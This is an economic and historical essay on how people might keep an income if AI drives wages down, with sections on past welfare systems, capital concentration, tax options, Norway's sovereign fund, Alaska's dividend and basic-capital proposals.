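Working-age adults get the weakest protection, although they can vote. In *The safety net should work for working-age adults*, Bauer et al. (2024) find that social insurance cut poverty in 2017 by 69% among older Americans, 60% among disabled adults and 44% among children. They also find that poor adults with no dependents and no officially recognized disability are notably underserved. In 2025, 27.3% of working-age Americans who did not work were poor, compared with 4.3% of those who did.

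Those who do get help must keep proving that they qualify. To receive Social Security disability benefits, a worker must show that a medical condition will prevent substantial paid work for at least a year, and officials reject most first applications. Unemployment insurance usually lasts 26 weeks or less. Adults without children can generally receive food assistance for only three months in three years unless they work or train for 80 hours a month, and the 2025 law extended this rule to people as old as 64. Other countries have similar rules. Between 2012 and 2019, British officials could stop an unemployed person's benefit for up to three years for repeatedly refusing work.

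One reason may be that most unemployed people find work within months, so few join an organization for the unemployed. People with jobs also tend not to picture themselves without one, whereas nearly everyone expects to grow old.

Many people also think a job is better than a benefit. In a poll that Bruenig cites, 54% of Americans wanted the government to respond to AI unemployment by creating good jobs, and 17% favored direct income support. The White House's *Work Means More Than Making a Living* (2026) argues that work affects well-being at least as much as income does. At an event that Harvard's Ash Center describes, the conservative policy writer Oren Cass argued for generous support for people who cannot work and wage subsidies for those who can. These views suit an economy with enough jobs but offer little to people who could work if anyone would pay for their labor.

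### The English poor before and after 1834

English laborers once received unusually generous support even though they could not vote. From 1601, each parish had to provide for its own poor out of a local property tax. Bread became very expensive in the 1790s, and in May 1795 magistrates at Speenhamland, in Berkshire, drew up a scale that guaranteed every household a minimum weekly income, whether or not anyone in it had a job. The amount rose with the price of bread and the number of children. In one version, reproduced on the history site The Peel Web, a couple with two children were due 7 shillings and 6 pence a week when a large loaf cost 1 shilling, and 10 shillings and 3 pence when it cost 1 shilling and 6 pence. If the father earned less than that, the parish made up the difference.

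Parishes mostly used such scales only in years of high prices, according to the economic historian George Boyer. But they also paid allowances to large families and supported farm laborers who had no work in winter. Spending on relief rose from about 1% of GDP around 1750 to 2.7% in 1818–20, above the 2% peak that Lizzeri and Persico use. Boyer notes in *Politics and Welfare* that no other country in western Europe saw such a rapid increase.

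Boyer thinks the farmers who hired laborers wanted the parish to support those laborers through the winter. A grain farmer might need twenty men at harvest and only eight in January. If he laid off twelve and the parish fed them, they would still be there in August. Large farmers could arrange this because richer taxpayers had more votes in parish meetings. Shopkeepers and family farmers who hired nobody paid part of the cost. So the laborers' support depended on the value of their labor, even in the months when they did no work.

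Parliament ended this arrangement in 1834. The Poor Law Amendment Act put relief under a central commission and larger local unions of parishes, which weakened the farmers' control. Its sponsors wanted healthy adults to get help only inside a workhouse, where conditions were deliberately harsh. Relief per person, adjusted for prices, fell by 43% between 1831 and 1841. The Peel Web's *The reduction in poor relief in Northumberland* says the Act was meant to please middle-class people who had gained the vote in 1832 and disliked paying the tax that funded relief. Historians disagree about how strictly local officials applied the new rules. About 10% of the population still received some relief each year between 1850 and 1870.

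Laborers lost their relief when the people who had a use for them lost control of it. They had no vote before or after 1834, so a loss of political rights was not the cause, but without votes they could do little except protest.

Workers' votes did not help the poorest at first. Many working men in towns gained the vote in 1867, yet between 1871 and 1876 officials cut the number of people receiving relief outside workhouses by a third. People on relief could not vote. Working-class voters later got more from Parliament through separate programs that carried less shame, including old-age pensions in 1908 and sickness and unemployment insurance in 1911.

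### The samurai

Japan's samurai had been its ruling class, but they lost their income when the state no longer needed them as warriors. They made up about 5% of the population and received hereditary stipends. After the revolution of 1868, the new government wanted a modern army, and in January 1873 it made healthy men of every class liable for three years' service, according to TheCollector's *Why Did Japan Abolish the Samurai Class During the Meiji Restoration?*. The stipends took between a quarter and a third of government spending. The government offered to buy them out, and about a third of those eligible accepted. In 1876 it forced the rest to exchange their stipends for government bonds.

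A samurai received a bond that was worth 5 to 14 times his yearly stipend and paid 5% to 7% interest (Basco and Tang 2023, *The Samurai Bond*). The table gives worked examples.

| Yearly stipend (yen) | Value of the bond (yen) | Interest rate | Yearly interest (yen) | Share of old stipend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 280 | 7% | 19.6 | 98% |
| 120 | 1,320 | 6% | 79.2 | 66% |
| 6,000 | 42,000 | 5% | 2,100 | 35% |
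| 100,000 | 500,000 | 5% | 25,000 | 25% |

On paper, the poorest samurai lost almost nothing when interest fixed in yen replaced their old rice stipends. But inflation soared soon afterward, and the interest bought less each year. Samurai rioted in several places, and a mostly conscript army defeated the largest uprising in 1877.

The samurai did keep some property. The number of national banks rose from 6 to 153 in three years, and samurai and nobles supplied about three-quarters of the capital, though only 27% of the bonds, by value, went into these banks. Basco and Tang find that regions with more bonds and early railways later grew faster in trade, finance and other services. That growth was good for Japan, but it is weak evidence of how the typical samurai fared, because his bond was too small to live on.

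The abolition of samurai stipends is an imperfect test of what happens to people who are no longer needed. Japan had been at peace for two centuries, so most samurai had long worked as officials if they worked at all, and the government abolished the stipends mainly to save money. Most of the ministers who did so were samurai themselves, but they had salaries. Even so, a hereditary right did not protect people who were expensive to support, had no vote and could not defeat the government by force.

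### Social spending and the spread of the vote

The economic historian Peter Lindert tested the link between voting and spending more broadly in *Growing Public* (2004), using data from about twenty countries between 1880 and 1930. In 1880 no government spent much more than 1% of national income on relief, pensions, health and housing. By 1930 Germany spent nearly 5% and Denmark about 3%. Lindert found that spending rose as a larger share of adults voted, even after allowing for income and the population's age. Countries with elections but few voters spent no more than countries without elections. Spending also rose when women gained the vote.

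Voting does not explain everything in his data. The United States had a broad electorate, at least among white people, yet its social spending was only about 0.6% of GDP in 1930. Countries with older populations spent more, which fits what pensioners later achieved. Unions and socialist parties were growing in the same decades, and their influence is hard to separate from that of the vote. According to the OECD, social spending in 17 rich countries then rose from 7.9% of GDP in 1960 to 17.9% in 2000, during a period when nearly all of them already let every adult vote.

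### Which protections have held

People seem to need the vote to keep support for long. English laborers and samurai could not vote, and they lost their income within a few years. But the vote does not seem to be enough, since unemployed people have it and get little support. Voting seems to protect people best when they form a large, permanent group and know which program they depend on.

Universal coverage helps protect benefits by giving the middle class a reason to support them. In 1998 Walter Korpi and Joakim Palme found that countries that covered everyone reduced poverty more than countries that aimed benefits narrowly at the poor, because the middle class was willing to pay for programs it used. Later studies found a weaker pattern, so this is a tendency at best. Finnish child benefit and American pensions both fit it.

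Past contributions also seem to protect people, as Autor and Thompson would expect. A legal right alone has done less. Poor American families with children had a legal right to cash aid from 1935 until 1996, when Congress abolished it but did not dare abolish pensioners' right to benefits. The number of families receiving aid fell by about half within five years, though a strong job market accounts for part of that.

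The outcome when Congress does nothing can matter as much. The larger child credit ended because Congress did not act, while pensions continue unless Congress changes them. Pensioners are about to lose this advantage. According to the Social Security Trustees, the fund that pays retirement benefits will run out of reserves in 2032, and its income will then cover only 78% of benefits. A $2,000 monthly benefit would fall to $1,560 unless Congress acted. Congress will cover the shortfall if pensioners' political strength is as great as it appears.

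### If few people worked

Several of these protections depend on other people having jobs. If human labor lost its market value, a non-working spouse or child could no longer count on a relative's wage. Employers would have no reason to feed laborers through the winter, as English farmers did, because they would not need them for the harvest.

Pensions would also need another source of money. Social Security costs about 15.4% of taxable wages this year, or 5.3% of GDP. If taxable wages fell to a third of their present share of GDP, the same pensions would cost 46% of taxable wages. The country could still afford 5.3% of GDP by taxing other income, but retirees could no longer justify their pensions by pointing to a fund that workers had paid into, and they would have to compete with everyone else seeking money from the budget.

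Votes and universal coverage would survive better, because people without jobs could outvote everyone else in any election that still mattered. But they might disagree about whose benefits should take priority. Pensioners who had contributed for decades could resist sharing with 30-year-olds who had paid in for only a few years.

The people in most danger would be those who never got a first job. An American who left school in 2030 and never found work would not earn a Social Security pension of their own, because that takes about ten years of paid work. In old age they would have to rely on Supplemental Security Income, a means-tested program that in 2026 pays at most $994 a month, well below the poverty line, to people with no more than $2,000 in savings. Denmark bases its state pension on years of residence and funds it from general taxes, so a Dane who had never worked would still receive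 one.

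## Where could income come from if not from wages?

When income shifts away from wages, it goes to the owners of assets such as machines, buildings, land and companies. In the United States, the rich own a disproportionate share of these assets. The Federal Reserve estimates that in 2025 the richest tenth of households held nearly nine-tenths of the shares and mutual funds owned outside pension plans, while the poorer half held about 1%. The richest tenth also held a little over two-fifths of housing wealth and roughly half of pension wealth, compared with about a tenth of housing wealth and a few percent of pension wealth for the poorer half.

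In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel measure US inequality with Gini coefficients. A coefficient of 0 means everyone has the same amount, and 1 means one person has everything. The coefficient is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. About a quarter of Americans have no net wealth, and 42% owned no shares in 2022.

Owning assets does not guarantee a gain from AI. Real estate, usually the family home, makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans. A modest house does not help produce chips or robots. Most of its price pays for the building and for being near other people, and little pays for the land itself. The price of a median American house would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Land might become very valuable if machines needed it, but most homeowners own hardly any.

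Owners of chips and data centers earn high rents while computing power is scarce, but firms can build more, and each new generation of hardware makes the last one obsolete. AI companies can charge for models that rivals cannot easily copy, but researchers disagree about how long that advantage would last. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, expect AI software's share of income to jump and then shrink toward zero, because the hardware it runs on becomes the bottleneck. Wossnig (2026), in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, assumes that AI owners keep collecting about an eighth of output in licence fees, and perhaps a quarter. A tax on those fees would raise a lot of money under Wossnig's assumption, but eventually very little if software's share shrinks as Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka expect.

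### Would inequality grow without limit?

Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that wealth tends to concentrate over generations because rich people save more and earn higher returns. Most economists rejected this as an account of the past. Another hammer is worth little when there are already more hammers than hands, so saving by the rich pushed returns down and wages up. Trammell and Patel agree with the critics about the past but think AI would remove this correction, because robots that need no human hands would stay useful however many there were.

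Suppose capital earns 10% a year. One family has 100 and reinvests 80% of its return, so its fortune grows by 8% a year. Another has 10 and needs most of its return to live on, so its fortune grows by 2% a year. The first family starts out ten times as rich as the second and is about 174 times as rich after fifty years.

Trammell and Patel think the Gini coefficient for income would settle at around 0.95 if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest recorded in any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. If saving rates or returns were unequal, the coefficient would keep rising. They expect returns to stay unequal, partly because fast-growing companies now stay private for longer. Private firms' share of US corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%, and small investors can rarely buy into them. Trammell and Patel conclude that a global, highly progressive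 tax on capital would be essentially the only way to stop inequality from continuing to rise.

*Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht 2026) argues that capital would not accumulate without limit. Investors add machines only while a new machine earns enough to cover its loss of value and the return that savers demand. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year and savers want 3%, each new machine has to earn 33% of its price a year, however many there already are. If the return ever falls below that, accumulation stops, and capital's share of income might settle at 70% or 80%. This is a good argument that capital would not end up with all income, but even if its share stopped at 80%, workers would have a far smaller share than they have now.

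Albrecht also argues that workers would end up paying a capital tax through lower wages. If savers insist on a 3% return after tax, they will build fewer machines until the return before tax is high enough to give them that, and workers with less equipment produce and earn less. A global tax would stop owners from avoiding it by moving their capital abroad, but they could still decide not to build it. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Dos Capital* that a government can pay the revenue to the workers. Once wages are a small part of people's income, these payments can easily be worth more than the wages lost to the tax.

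The economist Tom Holden, whom Mowshowitz quotes, would rather tax consumption, arguing that inequality matters in what people consume, not in what they own. Trammell and Patel have since acknowledged that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue paid out equally, would cause no inefficiency in a simple model of their economy. But the tax would let ownership keep concentrating, and they worry about the political power that comes with concentrated ownership.

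Mowshowitz doubts that the debate addresses the right question. He sees little reason to expect that human property rights, or a government able to collect taxes, would survive if AI systems ran the economy.

### Replacing the lost wages

In a hypothetical economy that produces 100 units a year, workers receive 60 and owners of capital receive 40. AI raises output to 300, but wages fall to 15, so 285 goes to capital. Restoring workers' old income would take 45 units, about 16% of capital's income. Owners would still have 240, six times what they had before. The 45 units would also cover the taxes that workers used to pay, since workers would keep paying them out of their restored income.

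Letting workers share in the growth would cost much more. Keeping them at 60% of output would mean giving them 180 units instead of 60, which would take 165 units from capital, or 58% of its income.

The 16% holds only if the government can tax all 285 units. Some of that income has to pay for replacing worn-out and obsolete machines, and some may belong to foreigners or move abroad.

| What the government can tax | Amount | Rate needed to raise 45 |
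|---|---|---|
| All of capital's income | 285 | 16% |
| What remains if a third goes on replacing equipment | 190 | 24% |
| Half of that remainder, if the other half is out of reach abroad | 95 | 47% |

Prices could change too. Suppose workers used to spend 20 of their 60 units on rent. If rents tripled and all other prices halved, the same standard of living would cost 80 units, and the transfer would have to be 65 units, or 23% of all capital income.

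Trammell and Patel expect capital to become more mobile. Owners rarely ship factories abroad, but they can invest new money elsewhere. If capital earns 5% a year, a country that attracts all the new investment needs around a decade to have twice as much capital as a rival that started with the same amount. At 100%, the country needs a year. Owners could also build robot factories anywhere, since the factories would not need a skilled population nearby.

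A country with no AI companies would find it harder to tax income from AI. In Wossnig's simulation, a country like Britain pays licence fees to foreign owners of AI, and most of this money leaves before taxes on profits, robots or compute can reach it. Foreign owners gradually acquire about 70% of the country's capital. Only taxes on sales made inside the country, or on the fees as they cross the border, work well. These results depend on Wossnig's assumptions about fees. Such taxes can also meet foreign opposition. Canada dropped its tax on the revenue of large digital companies in June 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it.

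### What should the government tax?

Korinek and Lockwood would start by taxing consumption. A consumption tax with a constant rate takes the same share of money whenever people spend it, so nobody can avoid it by saving more or less. It also taxes existing wealth as people spend it, and most rich countries already collect one.

In the imaginary economy, suppose that after the transfer owners invest 120 units and consume 120, while workers consume 60, as before. Workers pay the tax too, so the rate has to be 37.5% for owners to pay 45. That is high but not unthinkable, since Denmark and Sweden charge 25% on most purchases. If owners consumed only 60, the rate would have to be 75%.

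Taxing consumption would therefore work badly if the economy spent most of its output on building more machines. Korinek and Lockwood think this could happen once AGI systems absorb most resources. In that case, they recommend taxing AGI capital directly, which they compare to harvesting because taking more now leaves less to grow. In a simple version of their model, the best yearly tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, which Korinek and Lockwood put at around 4%. At that rate, raising 45 units would take a capital stock of 1,125 units, or 3.75 times yearly output.

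They would not tax compute or robots before then, because such a tax discourages firms from building the machines that make the country richer. A tax on tokens, the small pieces of text AI companies bill for, should apply to consumers' purchases but not to business use. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) estimates the effects of a tax heavy enough to stop automation. In one scenario, total consumption falls by 15% and the capital stock by 39%. But in the same model, automation that raises overall consumption can leave low-skilled people with little wealth worse off unless they receive transfers or a share of the capital.

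Growiec and colleagues compare policies by how far they reduce inequality, and favor taxing capital or spreading its ownership. They think a token tax would help at first but matter less as income from software becomes less important. Land cannot be moved abroad to avoid a tax, but Trammell and Patel estimate that all natural resources provide no more than about 5% of world income. In the imaginary economy, 5% would be 15 units, so even taking all of it would raise only a third of the 45 units.

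### Norway's fund

A government can also own capital instead of taxing it. Norway has put its oil revenue into a fund that was worth 22.014 trillion kroner on September 30, 2026, according to NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026). That is more than $2 trillion, or nearly 4 million kroner for each of about 5.6 million residents. In June, shares made up 72.1% of the fund and bonds and similar investments 25.8%, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *The investments* (2026). The fund invests only outside Norway, so Norway owns part of large AI companies abroad even though it has none of its own.

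The fund's money goes into Norway's national budget, not to individuals as checks, and helps pay for the services and benefits that everyone uses. Under a guideline from 2001, the government may spend about as much each year as it expects the fund to earn after inflation. The government first estimated this return at 4% of the fund and lowered the estimate to 3% from the 2018 budget, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Fiscal policy in 2026*. For 2026 the government plans to spend 2.7% of the fund, or 12.6% of the trend output of the economy outside oil, according to *The Revised National Budget* (2026).

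The imaginary economy would need 15% of its output to replace the lost wages, a little more than Norway takes from its fund. A fund earning 3% a year would have to be worth five times yearly output to provide that. Norway's was worth about 4.9 times the output of its non-oil economy in 2024, according to the IMF. So a public fund could replace the lost wages on its own, but Norway needed almost three decades and a lot of oil revenue to build one that size. A fund that earned more could be smaller, and AI might raise returns.

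The value of such a fund also moves with markets. Norway's fund fell by 670 billion kroner between July and September 2026, and investment losses accounted for less than half of the drop.

Elected politicians control Norway's fund. The *Government Pension Fund Global Half-year report 2026* describes the Norwegian people as the owners, with the government and parliament acting for them. The Ministry of Finance sets the rules and a branch of the central bank does the investing. The spending guideline is a political agreement, so a majority in parliament could drop it. Governments have mostly kept to it, helped by high taxes, which mean the budget does not depend on the fund alone.

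### Alaska's dividend

Alaska has paid a yearly dividend to almost every resident, including children, since 1982. The money comes from the state's Permanent Fund, which voters approved in 1976 and which receives at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties. The dividend was $1,000 in the first year and $2,072 in 2015.

In *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2022), Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu tested whether Alaska's dividend made people work less. They compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that had resembled it before 1982. Through 2014, the dividend had no effect on the share of people with jobs, but part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. They think some people did cut back, but that everyone's extra spending created enough jobs in shops and other local services to make up for it. The finding is good evidence about a modest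 payment, but it provides little evidence about an income large enough to live on, and none about an economy in which employers do not want more workers when customers spend more.

The dividend's political history is more relevant to AI. Alaska has no state income tax or sales tax, so it faced a large deficit when oil prices collapsed after 2014. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for the dividend, and residents got $1,022 each instead of about $2,050. A state senator and two former senators sued. Alaska's constitution protects the fund's principal, but in 2017 the state Supreme Court ruled that the legislature has to approve the dividend each year like any other spending, and that the governor can veto it.

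Since 2018 the state has drawn around 5% of the fund's value each year and divided the money between dividends and public services. The legislature has not paid the full dividend under the old formula since 2015. In 2025 the dividend was $1,000, while the old formula would have given about $3,800. By then the fund had grown to more than $80 billion, or over $100,000 per resident.

In a 1999 advisory vote, 83% of Alaska voters opposed using the Permanent Fund's earnings to pay for government. Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 after promising full dividends, but the cuts needed to pay for them, especially to the state university, led to a campaign to recall him. The dividend had broad support, but it competed for money with schools and roads, which Alaskans were not paying for through taxes.

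### Individual accounts and cash

Under universal basic capital, each person would own a stake in the economy's capital and receive the income from it. Growiec and colleagues prefer this to a cash benefit because the income grows with the capital stock and nobody has to vote for an increase. A benefit fixed in money would become negligible relative to a fast-growing economy, and the capital owners paying for it would lobby against increases.

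They add that people must not be able to sell or accumulate their stakes. In 1992, for example, Russia gave nearly every citizen a tradable voucher for shares in state companies. Inflation was eating up people's savings, so many sold their vouchers for very little, and a small number of buyers ended up with much of the country's industry.

Growiec and colleagues describe a plan from Garman (2025) that would make large firms hand part of their market value to a public fund, which would issue equal "supershares" to everyone. Contributions could depend on a firm's sales in the country, so that firms could not avoid them by moving abroad.

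The United States is trying this on a much smaller scale. Under the 2025 budget law, the government puts $1,000 in an investment account for each American child born from 2025 through 2028, and the money stays there until the child is about 18. If it grew 7% a year, each child would then have about $3,400. That would help pay for a first year of college but would not replace a wage.

Unconditional cash is the simplest way to help people who own nothing, since it starts at once and needs no stock of capital. Its main drawback is cost. Paying $1,000 a month to all 338 million Americans would take about $4.1 trillion a year, or 12% of national income, though the government would get some of this back by taxing people who did not need it.

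Another worry about a universal basic income is that people would stop working. In a study by Eva Vivalt and colleagues (2024), 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois received $1,000 a month for three years. They worked one to two hours a week less than others who received $50 a month. The drop in work would matter less if their labor were worth little. No country has yet made a universal basic income permanent.

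### Proposals made in 2026

Most of the American proposals Wossnig lists would tax AI use, and two of them would set the revenue aside for workers.

| Who | Terms |
|---|---|
| Mark Cuban, investor | A federal charge on AI companies for each token |
| Mallory McMorrow, a Democrat who ran for the US Senate in Michigan | A token tax that pays into an AI Workforce Reinvestment Fund |
| Elizabeth Warren, US senator | A tax on the energy that data centers use |
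| Gabriel Weinberg, head of the search company DuckDuckGo | A 10% surcharge on token charges, set aside for displaced workers |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | A 3% levy on revenue from the use of AI models |

These taxes would raise little now. If American customers spent $200 billion a year on AI models, a 3% levy would raise $6 billion, about $18 per American, and a 10% surcharge would raise about $59 per American. They might still be worth having as a start, because increasing an existing tax is easier than introducing a new one.

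Charging per token also has practical flaws, which the writer Dave Friedman raised in reply to Cuban. AI companies decide how to divide text into tokens, so they could reduce the count without changing the service. Prices per token have fallen so fast that a fixed charge would soon be either prohibitive or trivial. And a tax that applied only to American companies would send customers to foreign ones. Taxing a percentage of revenue, as Weinberg and Amodei suggest, avoids the first two problems. Applying the tax to all sales in the country, including those by foreign companies, would deal with the third.

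Paolo Natali argues in *Who Should Own the Robots?* (The New Republic, 2026) that displaced workers should own the capital that replaced them, because a check is only "a temporary salve." But shares in a single former employer are a risky source of income, and people who never worked there would get none.

### A yearly grant or an owned share

Alaska's dividend was legally a grant, although it looked like a share of a fund. Residents could not sell it or sue for it, and politicians halved it without taking anyone's property. If each Alaskan had owned an account worth $100,000, the governor would have had to take it from them openly, and the US Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes.

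That protection has limits, because governments sometimes seize people's savings. In late 2010, Hungary told about 3 million people with private pension accounts that they would lose future state pension rights unless they moved the money to the state. Nearly all did, and the government collected roughly $14 billion. Foreign holdings can also be vulnerable. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves in 2022 after it invaded Ukraine. A fund like Norway's depends on other countries respecting its ownership.

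A company's controlling owners can also take value from small shareholders without taking their shares. Suppose a company is worth $100 and has 100 shares, each worth $1. If the controlling owners have it sell them 100 new shares at 10 cents each, the company is worth $110 and each share is worth 55 cents. Courts often stop such deals when shareholders can afford to sue, but someone whose whole income came from a few shares might not be able to. A public fund that held everyone's shares together could vote them and hire lawyers, although politicians would control the fund.

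One advantage of grants over shares is that a government can raise them quickly when many people need help. Shares pay least when markets crash, and newborns would get none unless someone set some aside for them. A country could combine the two by paying cash grants at first while it built up a fund or individual accounts. It would need to start while wages were still high enough to give workers some leverage over how the shares were divided.
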